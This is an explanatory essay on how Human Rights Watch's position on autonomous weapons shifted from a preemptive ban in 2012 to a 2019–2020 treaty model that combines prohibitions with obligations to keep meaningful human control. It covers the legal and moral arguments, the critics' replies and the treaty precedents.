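# Human Rights Watch's move from a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons to a treaty of prohibitions and regulations

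## Why did Human Rights Watch first call for a complete ban?

A fully autonomous weapon, popularly called a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, a nongovernmental organisation that investigates abuses in peace and war, and the International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) at Harvard Law School called for a treaty banning such weapons before anyone had built one. Their case for a ban left almost no room for regulation, but in 2019 and 2020 they proposed a different treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

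The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations, pressed governments for a ban. Human Rights Watch co-founded it in 2012 and coordinated it after its public launch in April 2013. Governments discussed the issue mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. They held three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016 and began formal talks in a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017.

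Others had asked for limits before Human Rights Watch did. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics founded in 2009, had urged states to discuss arms control for military robots, and Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, had called for a ban in early 2012. Even so, Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, recalled in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* that the subject had been largely unknown outside a small community of soldiers, scientists, ethicists and lawyers. A writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, noted that people had tended to confuse the issue with that of drones, which have human pilots. The US Defense Department issued a policy on autonomy in weapons in the same month as Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, and Amoroso, an Italian international lawyer,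 credits the two documents together with boosting the debate.

### The 2012 report

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into three types by how much humans are involved. "Human-in-the-loop" weapons fire only on a person's command. "Human-on-the-loop" weapons select targets and fire by themselves while an operator watches and can override them. "Human-out-of-the-loop" weapons select targets and fire without any human input.

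*Losing Humanity* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It applied that term to all "out-of-the-loop" weapons, which act without human input, and to "on-the-loop" weapons, which a human can override, if supervision was so limited that the human might as well be absent. The test was whether the person could really stop an attack. The report cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but thought an override useless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". It treated defensive systems that respond automatically to incoming munitions, which many countries already had, only as precursors to fully autonomous weapons.

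In its report, Human Rights Watch cited a prediction by "some military and robotics experts" that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years. In its press release, it attributed the prediction to "many experts" and added that some expected the weapons even sooner. Goose argued against waiting because it would be harder to persuade countries to give up the technology once they had invested in it.

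Human Rights Watch therefore recommended that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a treaty and national laws, and start reviewing technologies and components that could lead to such weapons. It also called on roboticists to write a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons.

### The legal and moral case

The first part of the argument rests on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a soldier who has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant. It argues that better sensors would not solve the problem, because the soldier has to read the other person's intentions from tone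 of voice, expression and posture in a setting no programmer foresaw.

Proportionality, which is harder still to satisfy, forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The usual test is whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack. In *Making the Case*, a response to critics, Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that reasonableness is partly an ethical judgement that no one can define ahead of time for every situation. It also argued that the judgement must be made at the moment of the attack. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon relies on the manufacturer's predictions, but the facts may have changed by the time the weapon picks a target, and nobody is weighing them at that point.

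Human Rights Watch became less confident in this claim over the years. In 2012 it wrote that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable of meeting" the law's standards. By 2016 it wrote that the weapons "would likely be unable to comply reliably" with it. A prediction about what software will never do is difficult to defend, and the other arguments for a ban do not depend on one.

Human Rights Watch argued that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for unlawful harm done by an autonomous weapon. A crime requires both an act and a state of mind, usually intent, and a machine has no state of mind. The commander would not have ordered the particular attack. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but it would not apply because a robot cannot commit a crime. Programmers and manufacturers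 would be criminally liable only if they had meant the weapon to do wrong. Civil suits would run into sovereign immunity, which shields governments from claims over their use of weapons, and in the United States contractors who build to government specifications share much of that protection. A compensation fund could pay victims without proof of fault, but it would not hold anyone responsible.

Another objection is that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity however accurate they became. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, distinguished whether machines can target properly from whether they should hold the power of life and death even if they can. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) said they should not. On this view, dignity depends on how a person comes to be killed. An algorithm treats its victim as an object because it cannot grasp,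 as a human deciding to kill can, what a life is worth and what its loss means. The argument covers enemy soldiers as much as civilians, which matters a good deal for regulation.

*Heed the Call* is mostly about the Martens Clause, which was meant to turn such moral concerns into legal ones. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the rights of people under occupation. Under its modern version, when no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about its force. The narrowest reading is that customary law still applies where treaties are silent. The widest is that offending humanity or public conscience is enough to make a weapon unlawful. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle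 view and used the clause as a guide for interpreting other rules. Human Rights Watch did not commit itself to the widest reading. It argued that the clause at least gives states a standard to apply to new technology, and that they had applied it when they banned blinding lasers in 1995.

Human Rights Watch cited polls, open letters and government statements as evidence of the public conscience. A 2013 survey of Americans found that 55 percent opposed the trend towards autonomous weapons, rising to 73 percent among active-duty military personnel. A 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries put opposition at 56 percent. These majorities are not overwhelming, and Human Rights Watch itself warned that the wording of a question can sway the answers and that respondents may not be thinking morally at all. It gave more weight to experts who had considered the matter at length, such as the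 more than 3,500 scientists who had signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban. The United States was not persuaded. It told the CCW in 2015 that the Martens Clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, "much less a weapon that does not currently exist", but accepted the clause as a framework for moral discussion.

Besides its legal objections, Human Rights Watch feared that autonomous weapons would remove restraints that no treaty provides. Soldiers feel compassion and a reluctance to kill, and they sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, but a dictator with robots would not have to worry about refusal. Leaders who risk fewer of their own troops might also go to war more readily, and the burden of the fighting would shift to civilians.

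### The critics

Michael Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, wrote the most detailed early reply, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing two kinds of illegality. Some weapons, such as biological weapons, are unlawful in themselves, even when used against enemy troops. Others are lawful but can be used unlawfully, as when someone fires a rifle at a civilian. A weapon is unlawful in itself for being indiscriminate only if, given its intended use, there are no circumstances in which an attacker could use it discriminately.

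Schmitt's example was the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. It was too inaccurate to fire lawfully at a city, but an army could lawfully fire it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian at all may still be lawful if used against a tank formation in remote desert, or by warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. Schmitt accepted that a weapon built for cities would have to tell soldiers from civilians reliably or be unlawful in itself, and that one built for empty places would need limits on area or time to keep it there.

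He also doubted that human judgement deserved so much trust. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. As for compassion, he pointed to Rwanda and the Balkans as evidence of the harm emotion can do in war. The comparison between humans and machines is still in dispute. Heller returned to it in *The Fetishization of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) to answer critics who thought him too optimistic about machines.

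Schmitt's last objection was that it was too early for a ban. "No such weapons have even left the drawing board", he wrote, and he argued that banning them based on guesses would rule out any that might harm fewer civilians than existing weapons do.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, centred their case on that loss. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. A scouting robot might first flag a threat and leave the decision to a soldier. A later version might fire unless the soldier vetoed it, and a still later one might ask permission only when it predicted civilian harm above some threshold. It is hard to say at which step a ban should apply. They expected responsible states to begin with easy settings, such as missile defence and undersea warfare, and with crude rules, for instance that the weapon must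 not fire if it detects any human within a set distance of the target.

They called a wait-and-see policy "shortsighted and faulty", and wanted legal reviews of new weapons, along with codes of conduct that states would develop as the technology matured. In *Armed Robots*, an article in The New Republic, they again accepted that the weapons might need special regulation, but thought it morally wrong to ban research before anyone knew its benefits. They had a weaker answer to the objection about dignity. They conceded that it rests on a principle one either accepts or does not, but guessed that people used to self-driving cars would come to see it differently.

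### Why regulation would not do

In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch rebutted 16 of its critics' contentions. Several amounted to a proposal to allow the weapons where they could do little harm. Anderson and Waxman, writing with Daniel Reisner, had suggested using them against isolated targets in deserts and to intercept rockets. John Lewis, in the *Yale Law Journal*, had suggested robotic submarines. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, had raised the possibility of using them to strike mobile nuclear missile launchers when millions of lives were at stake.

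Human Rights Watch did not deny that such uses might be lawful, but argued that one can almost always imagine a lawful use for a bad weapon and that armies do not limit themselves to such uses. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, used to point out that a force could lawfully drop them on a military target in an unpopulated desert. But forces used them widely in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006, as Human Rights Watch had documented.

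This does not refute Schmitt's legal distinction, but shifts the dispute to a prediction about behaviour. The precedent applies well to weapons that an army can carry anywhere, when only the army's own promise limits their use. It applies less well when the limit is built into the machine, as Schmitt proposed, although Human Rights Watch expected repressive governments and armed groups to alter or override such programming. It hardly applies to missile defence, where the disagreement was partly about definitions. Anderson and Waxman followed the Pentagon's definition and counted existing systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome as autonomous. Human Rights Watch did not aim its ban at "automatic" systems, which run a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, and held that they could do the job just as well and more predictably.

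Human Rights Watch's general argument against regulation was that it would be harder to enforce than a ban. Any use of a banned weapon is a violation, but if the weapon is only regulated, somebody has to establish each time where and how a state used it and whether the rules allowed that. Commanders in desperate circumstances will also be tempted to stretch the rules. A ban attaches a stigma to the weapon, which can restrain even states that never sign. And a treaty can forbid development and production, whereas most of the law of war concerns use.

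Human Rights Watch had equally little confidence in national weapons reviews, the legal checks that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires before a state adopts a new weapon. Fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process, and no outside body monitors the results. Human Rights Watch also said it knew of no state that had stopped developing a weapon because it failed a review. That claim looks overstated, because Anderson and Waxman had written three years earlier that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. The objection that reviews vary from country to country was sounder.

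Some critics agreed that people should control weapons, but thought control during design and deployment was enough. Human Rights Watch replied that complex software behaves in ways its programmers cannot foresee, so people must also control the selection and engagement of targets in each attack. It concluded that only a ban could guarantee this control.

In 2018, Human Rights Watch still held in *Heed the Call* that regulations permitting fully autonomous weapons "would not suffice". It argued that confining the weapons to places with few civilians would leave civilian property at risk and would not protect the dignity of the soldiers there, and that weapons in an arsenal could still spread to users with no regard for either. It urged CCW states to negotiate a protocol banning them by the end of 2019. But it now linked control to prohibition more strongly than before, writing that requiring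 human control "is effectively the same as prohibiting weapons without such control". This made support for a ban appear considerably wider. Only 26 states had called for one, but almost every CCW party that spoke at the April 2018 meeting had stressed the need for human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch counted this emerging consensus as evidence that the public conscience was against the weapons.

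## What would the treaty proposed in 2019 and 2020 ban and require?

Human Rights Watch based its next proposal on the broad agreement among states that people should control the use of force. Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both its arms division and the Harvard clinic, wrote the proposal with her law students for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The coalition published it that November as *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). According to the International Human Rights Clinic (2020), the team studied government positions, older treaties and technical papers, and consulted lawyers, ethicists and technology experts.

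Two longer texts followed. In February 2020 Docherty answered 15 frequently asked questions about the proposal in a companion paper to *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. In October Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) examined earlier law for parallels to each element. These texts describe what a treaty should contain, but none is a draft treaty, and they leave the wording and many hard choices to negotiators.

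### Scope

The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The idea comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, the British weapons-law organisation. His *Target profiles*, published by Article 36 in 2019, sorts weapons by what the commander specifies. With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb, a person decides where and when force will land. With a mine or a missile-defence system, the person specifies a kind of target, and the weapon strikes wherever and whenever its sensors detect one.

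A weapon of the second sort needs a "target profile", a pattern of sensor data that represents the target. The profile for an anti-personnel mine might be any weight over 10 kilograms, and for an anti-vehicle mine any weight over 150 kilograms. Other weapons use the heat of an engine, the sound of a ship or a radar signature. The profile only approximates the intended target, so a mine meant for enemy soldiers will also explode under a farmer or a cow.

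Under this definition, the treaty does not need to distinguish "automatic" from "autonomous" weapons, as Human Rights Watch had done to keep missile defences out of its proposed ban. The definition also covers a lot of existing equipment. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which uses a similarly broad definition, counts point-defence systems, anti-radiation missiles and many loitering munitions as autonomous weapons.

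Docherty replied that the treaty would cover far more weapons than it restricted. The wide scope would make states examine every system that selects and engages targets from sensor data, so that no dangerous system was left out by definition. The restrictions would be narrower and forward-looking. This slightly understates the treaty's demands, because Docherty (2020), in the June chapter *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*, wrote that the positive obligations apply to all of these systems. An old system might meet them easily, but its owner would still have to show that it did.

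### The obligations

The treaty would first require states to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". This general obligation would guide how the other rules are interpreted and close loopholes that the drafters had not foreseen. Because it concerns what people do rather than a particular machine, it would not become obsolete as technology changes. The phrase "use of force" also extends the obligation beyond war to policing, which humanitarian law does not govern. Human Rights Watch added that the obligation would cover algorithms used earlier in the targeting process, since modern armies divide the decision to attack among many people and machines.

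The treaty would also contain two prohibitions on developing, producing and using weapons that are unacceptable however carefully an army uses them. One covers systems that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave the example of a system too complex for its users to understand, perhaps because it applies force on the basis of machine learning or can change critical settings without human permission.

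The other prohibition covers systems that use target profiles to attack people. In November 2019 the Campaign wrote that the treaty "could" prohibit such systems "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". The February paper dropped the "could" and listed the ban among the treaty's prohibitions. Docherty went back to "could extend" in her June chapter, which closely restates the 2019 text. By October the ban was firm, and Human Rights Watch described it as covering systems that target humans "in morally or legally unacceptable ways". That wording hardly narrows the ban, because the unacceptable way is the use of a target profile and every weapon within the treaty's scope has one.

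Docherty put meaningful human control at the centre of the treaty because, she argued, most problems with autonomous weapons come from its absence. The ban on targeting people fits a little awkwardly with this reasoning, since it would apply even where control was adequate. It rests on the older objection based on human dignity. Human Rights Watch also warned of discrimination, because designers might choose target profiles that track age, gender or race, or a biased algorithm might produce such profiles unintentionally.

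For all other weapons within its scope, the treaty would impose positive obligations, requiring states to ensure that they use these weapons only with meaningful human control. Docherty added these obligations to deal with weapons that are acceptable in some uses and not in others. A state might have to make sure that operators understand a system before they switch it on, or that the system meets minimum standards of predictability and reliability. The treaty might also limit a weapon's use to a certain area or period. Docherty argued that these rules would make it unlawful to use a permitted weapon as though it were fully autonomous, and denied that they would weaken the ban by creating exceptions to it.

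The proposal also calls for standard treaty provisions, including reporting, verification, regular meetings and national laws with criminal penalties. The ban on development would apply to research only if the technology could be used solely for fully autonomous weapons or if its developers explicitly intended it for such weapons.

### What makes control meaningful

Docherty described human control as a spectrum from none to absolute, and said that flipping a switch to turn on a weapon is not enough control. Drawing on the positions of states and experts, she divided the factors that make control substantive into decision-making, technological and operational components.

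Under the decision-making components, operators should understand the environment, including who and what is in it, and how the weapon works, including what it might mistake for a target. They also need enough time to judge whether an attack would be lawful and ethical.

Technological components are features of the weapon itself. The weapon should be predictable, meaning it behaves as people expect, and reliable, meaning it does so consistently. It should be able to send relevant information to the operator, who should be able to intervene after activating it, for instance to call off an attack when civilians enter the area or soldiers surrender.

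The operational components limit when and where the weapon can work and what it can attack. Negotiators could restrict the size and nature of the area, the length of the operation and the types of target. They could also limit the delay between a person's legal assessment of an attack and the weapon's use of force, because a commander who checks a road at dawn knows little about who will be on it in the afternoon.

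The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots says that no single component is sufficient and that the components often work together. The proposal does not specify how many a weapon needs, whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another, or which ones the treaty should make compulsory.

Docherty defended "meaningful human control" against the reasonable objection that it is too abstract for a treaty. She answered that international law often relies on standards of this kind. Command responsibility, for instance, depends on whether the superior had "effective command and control". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had intervened unlawfully by funding the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that the funding did not give it the "effective control" needed to make it responsible for their violations of the laws of war. Other cases use "overall control". Docherty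 argued that such terms become clearer over time as courts, commentators and governments apply them.

The examples show that lawyers can work with a vague standard of control, but in each one a court asks after the event whether some people controlled other people. An engineer has to know in advance whether an override that allows ten seconds is good enough, and a court may not rule on that for many years.

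Ordinary weapons make the standard harder to define. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes an air strike with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Planners approve the target before take-off. The operator typically does not confirm it by sight, relying instead on the aircraft's systems and the planners' checks. If meaningful control required the person who releases a weapon to see what it will hit, many conventional strikes would not meet the standard. If the planners' work counts as part of that control, negotiators have to decide how much of it can also count for an autonomous weapon.

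### Four weapons under the proposed rules

Docherty discussed Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which detect incoming rockets or missiles and shoot them down. Both fall within the proposed treaty's scope because sensors pick the targets. But they operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, they fire at munitions rather than people, and a human can override them. She concluded that they "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" and that the final treaty would be unlikely to restrict them, though states would ultimately decide.

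She did not go through the other three cases this way. The papers mention machine learning only in general terms. The conclusions below about the gun and the loitering munition are inferences from the proposed rules.

Suppose an army mounts a gun on a border fence and sets it to fire at anything with the heat and shape of a person. The February and October 2020 versions would ban the gun, however closely someone supervised it. Under the 2019 version, if negotiators had not taken up the optional ban, the gun would have had to pass only the test of control. It might have passed, because it cannot move, it covers a known strip of land that the army can fence off, and an operator can switch it off.

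In Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), Maya Brehm explains why clearing the area is not a satisfactory answer. Soldiers may come to expect anyone found inside the danger zone to prove that they are not a target, even though the law presumes people are protected when there is doubt. A fence also does not help a soldier who walks into the zone to surrender.

If a guard watches the camera and decides when to fire, a person is choosing the target, so the gun falls outside the definition. The case is harder if the guard approves every figure the software highlights, with two seconds for each. The prohibitions might not apply then, but the general obligation should, because it covers the use of force with any machine.

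The proposal is least clear about machine learning. The February paper gives weapons that "apply force based on machine learning" as an example of systems too complex to understand. In October Human Rights Watch referred more narrowly to complex systems whose machine-learning algorithms "would produce unpredictable or inexplicable effects". Either wording would ban a weapon that keeps learning in the field and revises its own criteria for a target. It is less clear how the treaty would treat a weapon whose software recognises tanks in images and stays fixed after testing.

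Moyes's outline for regulation (Article 36, 2019) would prohibit target profiles built by machine learning if commanders do not know what actually triggers an attack and so cannot assess the risk of false positives. Moyes expected commanders to know the practical consequences of the sensor values, not the values themselves, and good testing might establish those consequences. But he warned that the things a trained system mistakes for a target may look nothing like one to a human. A strict reading of his test would rule out most weapons that identify targets with neural networks, while a looser reading would allow a fixed, well-tested system, subject to the positive obligations.

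The looser reading also has a difficulty, because predictability depends partly on where an army uses the weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the main risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. The same software might be predictable at sea but erratic in a city. That makes it hard to say that the weapon lacks human control "by its nature", and a ban on that basis starts to look like a regulation of the weapon's use.

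The last example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one looks for the heat of vehicle engines. There are people in the vehicles, but the target profile represents engines. Under Moyes's distinction between targeting people and harming them as an outcome, the second prohibition does not apply. The first probably does not apply either, since a commander can easily understand a profile of hot engines. The munition is therefore permitted, subject to the positive obligations.

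Those could still be demanding. Article 36 uses almost the same example to show that a commander must know that civilian vehicles also match the profile. The treaty would probably allow a launch against a column of tanks in empty desert, over a small area and for a few minutes, but probably not one where the munition circled for hours over a road that civilians also use.

The result is a little uncomfortable for the argument from dignity. The treaty would allow a weapon to kill a tank crew because a sensor matched their engine, even though no human considered them at that moment. The boundary between targeting vehicles and targeting people could also be hard to police, since a profile tuned to motorcycles would come close to a profile of their riders. Negotiators on landmines have met the same problem with anti-vehicle mines whose fuzes are so sensitive that a person can set them off.

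### The precedents

Human Rights Watch wrote *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* to show states that they would not have to create a treaty from scratch. It conceded that no single source was a model for the whole treaty.

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions has the structure closest to the proposed treaty's. Article 48 sets out the general rule of distinction. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions, such as verifying their targets and giving warning when they can. Human Rights Watch also compared the reasons for the two treaties. States negotiated the protocol partly in response to new technology, since the Hague Regulations of 1907 predated aerial bombing.

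These articles restrict attacks but do not ban the development or production of a weapon. For such a ban, Human Rights Watch relied on the treaties against chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Most of those treaties have an article headed "General Obligations", but the report acknowledges that this article contains specific prohibitions and duties rather than an overarching principle.

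The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a looser match. Its first article sets out the treaty's aims and, as Human Rights Watch admitted, does not strictly speaking create an obligation. Later articles set out what states must do to meet those aims. Article 7, for example, requires a state to assess whether weapons it means to export could be used to violate humanitarian law, and to refuse the sale if the risk is "overriding". Because the treaty is about sales, negotiators can learn from it how to write a positive obligation, but not what the operator of a weapon needs to know.

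The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a better precedent for the prohibition on weapons without human control. It bans anti-personnel mines that explode when a person steps on or comes near them, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, though the explosive may be identical. With a remote-controlled mine, as one member state put it, a soldier "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision". The parallel is weaker for weapons between these extremes. A banned mine has no operator at the moment it explodes, whereas many autonomous weapons would have one with some information and some ability to intervene. The Mine Ban Treaty is no help in deciding how much of each is enough for human control.

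Human Rights Watch relied mainly on human rights law to support the ban on targeting people, beginning with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which recognizes "inherent dignity". It also cited the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a disarmament treaty that mentions the dignity of victims. But that passage concerns help for people the weapons have already injured, and gives little guidance on how an attacker may choose targets. Article 36 had found more useful examples in rules that treat weapons differently when the target is a person, including the bans on exploding bullets and on the anti-personnel use of incendiary weapons, and the stricter treatment of anti-personnel mines.

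The October report drew on *Principled Artificial Intelligence* for its components of control. That study, by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, covered 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and civil society. Human control of technology appeared in 64 percent of them, and non-discrimination in almost 90 percent. Many also included the principles that people should be able to understand a system's decisions and to intervene in them, which correspond to a decision-making and a technological component. This is evidence that the ideas were familiar, but weak evidence that states would accept them as binding rules for weapons, because the documents are not treaties and the researchers chose them for variety and influence.

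The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the only one of the main precedents in which states banned an emerging weapon before anyone had used it. It also left them free to use lasers for surgery and against military equipment. Human Rights Watch had already relied on it in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), a memorandum to CCW delegates. Crootof (2015), an American law professor, replied sharply in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She listed 12 conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, and found that only one, pressure from civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She argued that states knew what they were giving up with blinding lasers and could often dazzle an enemy temporarily instead, whereas autonomous weapons were a broad and poorly defined class with military advantages that nothing else offered.

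The October report conceded that blinding lasers were "a narrower class of weapons" but held that they proved a line could be drawn. The 2019 and 2020 model answers part of Crootof's criticism by separating weapons that states should give up from those they may keep. She had suggested that states may be willing to regulate what they will not prohibit. The model does less to address her point that violations would be hard to detect. An inspector can examine a laser and work out what it does to eyes, but two munitions that look identical may differ only in their software, or in how well the person who launched them understood what they would attack.

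## Why did the position change, and how much of it changed?

Human Rights Watch does not appear to have published its reasons for moving from a ban alone to a treaty that also includes regulations. Docherty did give reasons for each part of the proposed treaty, and they suggest what she thought a ban alone would miss.

### Docherty's reasons

Docherty wanted the general obligation because a rule about conduct would still apply as technology changed and would leave fewer loopholes. Human Rights Watch also wanted the obligation to cover targeting decisions spread across many people and machines.

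Suppose one program picks out a building from surveillance data, another assigns a drone to it, and an officer approves that strike and forty others. No single machine both selects and attacks a target, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons might not apply, but a duty to keep human control over the use of force would.

The positive obligations were for weapons that are acceptable as designed but that an army could use without proper control. In her February paper for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Docherty argued that these obligations would not weaken the ban, because they "fill a gap" by dealing with weapons the ban does not cover. She also thought they would encourage innovation, since states could develop new systems as long as they were used only with meaningful human control.

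This addresses the fear that regulation would legalise banned weapons, but not Human Rights Watch's own 2016 argument that armies seldom limit a weapon to its harmless uses once they have stockpiled it.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of the ideas were older than the 2019 proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates, had already made control central to its argument. It argued that if the law required control, a court could convict a commander for using any weapon without it, whether or not the weapon then did anything unlawful.

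A requirement of human control would govern how people use weapons of every kind, but in 2016 Human Rights Watch did not propose a treaty based on it. It still held that only a prohibition could guarantee control, and wrote that a preemptive ban "amounts to a requirement of meaningful human control". When it announced the memorandum, Human Rights Watch (2016) asked countries to retain control and ban fully autonomous weapons, as if they were a single demand.

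The memorandum's precedents supported regulation as well as prohibition. Human Rights Watch cited the bans on biological and chemical weapons, whose effects nobody can control after release. But it also cited a 1907 Hague convention that allowed states to lay unanchored naval mines but required them to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. And it noted that international environmental law imposes a positive obligation to control substances that could harm unintended victims. Docherty's treaty would later impose the same kind of duty on the users of weapons.

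The rest of the model came largely from Article 36, whose *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) suggested defining "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as autonomous weapons systems that operate without the necessary human control. Under this definition, weapons without the necessary control are a subset of autonomous weapons systems, whereas Human Rights Watch's term "fully autonomous weapons" referred only to that subset.

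Moyes worked out the larger class in *Target profiles*, in August 2019. CCW delegates still disagreed about the subject of their talks, and he thought some states wanted to keep it narrow because they worried about the consequences for weapons they already owned. Germany had proposed considering only machines that reason towards a goal without having a set of pre-defined goals. In Moyes's terms, such a weapon would create its own target profile. Article 36 thought this category was an unsatisfactory starting point for the debate but a good candidate for one of the treaty's prohibitions.

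He suggested prohibiting weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force, weapons for which nobody can properly understand those conditions, and weapons that target people. Users of any sensor-based weapon would have to understand it and limit the time and place of its use. Apart from the general obligation, his proposal is very close to the treaty that Docherty proposed three months later.

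Moyes's reasoning fit the old position less well than hers did. He argued that control always depends partly on how people behave, so the problem does not lie in one set of objects. If he was right, no ban on a kind of weapon can ensure human control by itself, which contradicts what Human Rights Watch had concluded in 2016.

In her June chapter, Docherty cites a follow-up note by Article 36 for the treaty's scope and the 2016 memorandum for its emphasis on control. Article 36 (2020) described the broad scope as an approach it shared with the Campaign. Docherty and Article 36 differed over definitions, however. Article 36's *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019) presents a scheme that avoids settling what autonomy or human control is, while Docherty made an account of meaningful control the core of hers. Article 36 also wanted enough states and organisations to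 "speak the same policy language". That may have been a practical reason for the Campaign to adopt the structure, though Docherty does not give it as one.

### The case against banning a category

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that a ban modelled on the landmine treaty was poorly suited to autonomous weapons. They concluded that states cannot ban these weapons as a category, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary from IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Rosert works.

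They compared the Campaign with the earlier efforts against landmines and blinding lasers, which were recognisable objects that caused injuries people could picture. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and use for only part of a mission. It often leaves no visible trace on the weapon and causes no characteristic wound. The name "killer robots" attracted press attention but made the problem sound like science fiction, which helped opponents call a treaty premature.

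Rosert and Sauer also worried about part of the legal case. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, they pointed out that a weapon opposed because it cannot tell civilians from soldiers becomes acceptable once people believe it can. They wanted campaigners to put the argument from human dignity first. In their comparison of the campaigns, they also recommended asking for a positive obligation to keep human control, rather than a ban.

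The new model fits much of this advice, but Rosert and Sauer's comparison cannot have caused the change. It appeared in 2020, after the Campaign had published its treaty elements, which Rosert and Sauer cited as a sign that the Campaign was already moving toward their position. Sauer was also close to the Campaign. *Stepping back from the brink* lists him as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the Campaign, and his 2016 paper *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argued that the time for a ban had come. Several people in the same circle seem to have changed their emphasis within a few years of each other, though Docherty added the positive obligation without dropping the ban.

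The closest thing to a reply is about where to negotiate. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the landmine campaigners left the CCW after one failed review conference, and the opponents of cluster munitions left after one attempt. The campaigners against autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles over ten years. So they did not copy their predecessors in every respect, but this does not answer the objection to banning a category of weapons.

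The landmine treaty provides a better answer. Human Rights Watch noted in 2016 that the treaty bans a Claymore mine with a tripwire but not the same mine when a soldier detonates it. A weapons ban can therefore depend on how a device operates as well as what it is.

### What Human Rights Watch gave up

The two positions differ in the following ways.

| | Position up to 2018 | Model of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
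| Scope | Fully autonomous weapons | Every weapon that selects and engages targets from sensor data |
| Banned | Weapons without meaningful human control | Weapons that lack such control by their nature, and weapons that target people |
| Permitted | Other weapons, with no new rules | Other sensor-based weapons, if people keep meaningful control over their use |
| Limits on time and place | An inadequate substitute for a ban | One of several ways to help make control meaningful |

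There is a good case that Human Rights Watch gave up nothing. It had come to define fully autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control, and the new treaty would still ban them. Docherty wrote in June 2020 that they "cross the threshold of acceptability and should be banned". Many of the weapons she proposed to regulate, such as missile defences, were ones the earlier ban would not have covered, so the new treaty would add rules for them. Human Rights Watch had also maintained since 2016 that a ban and a requirement of human control were equivalent.

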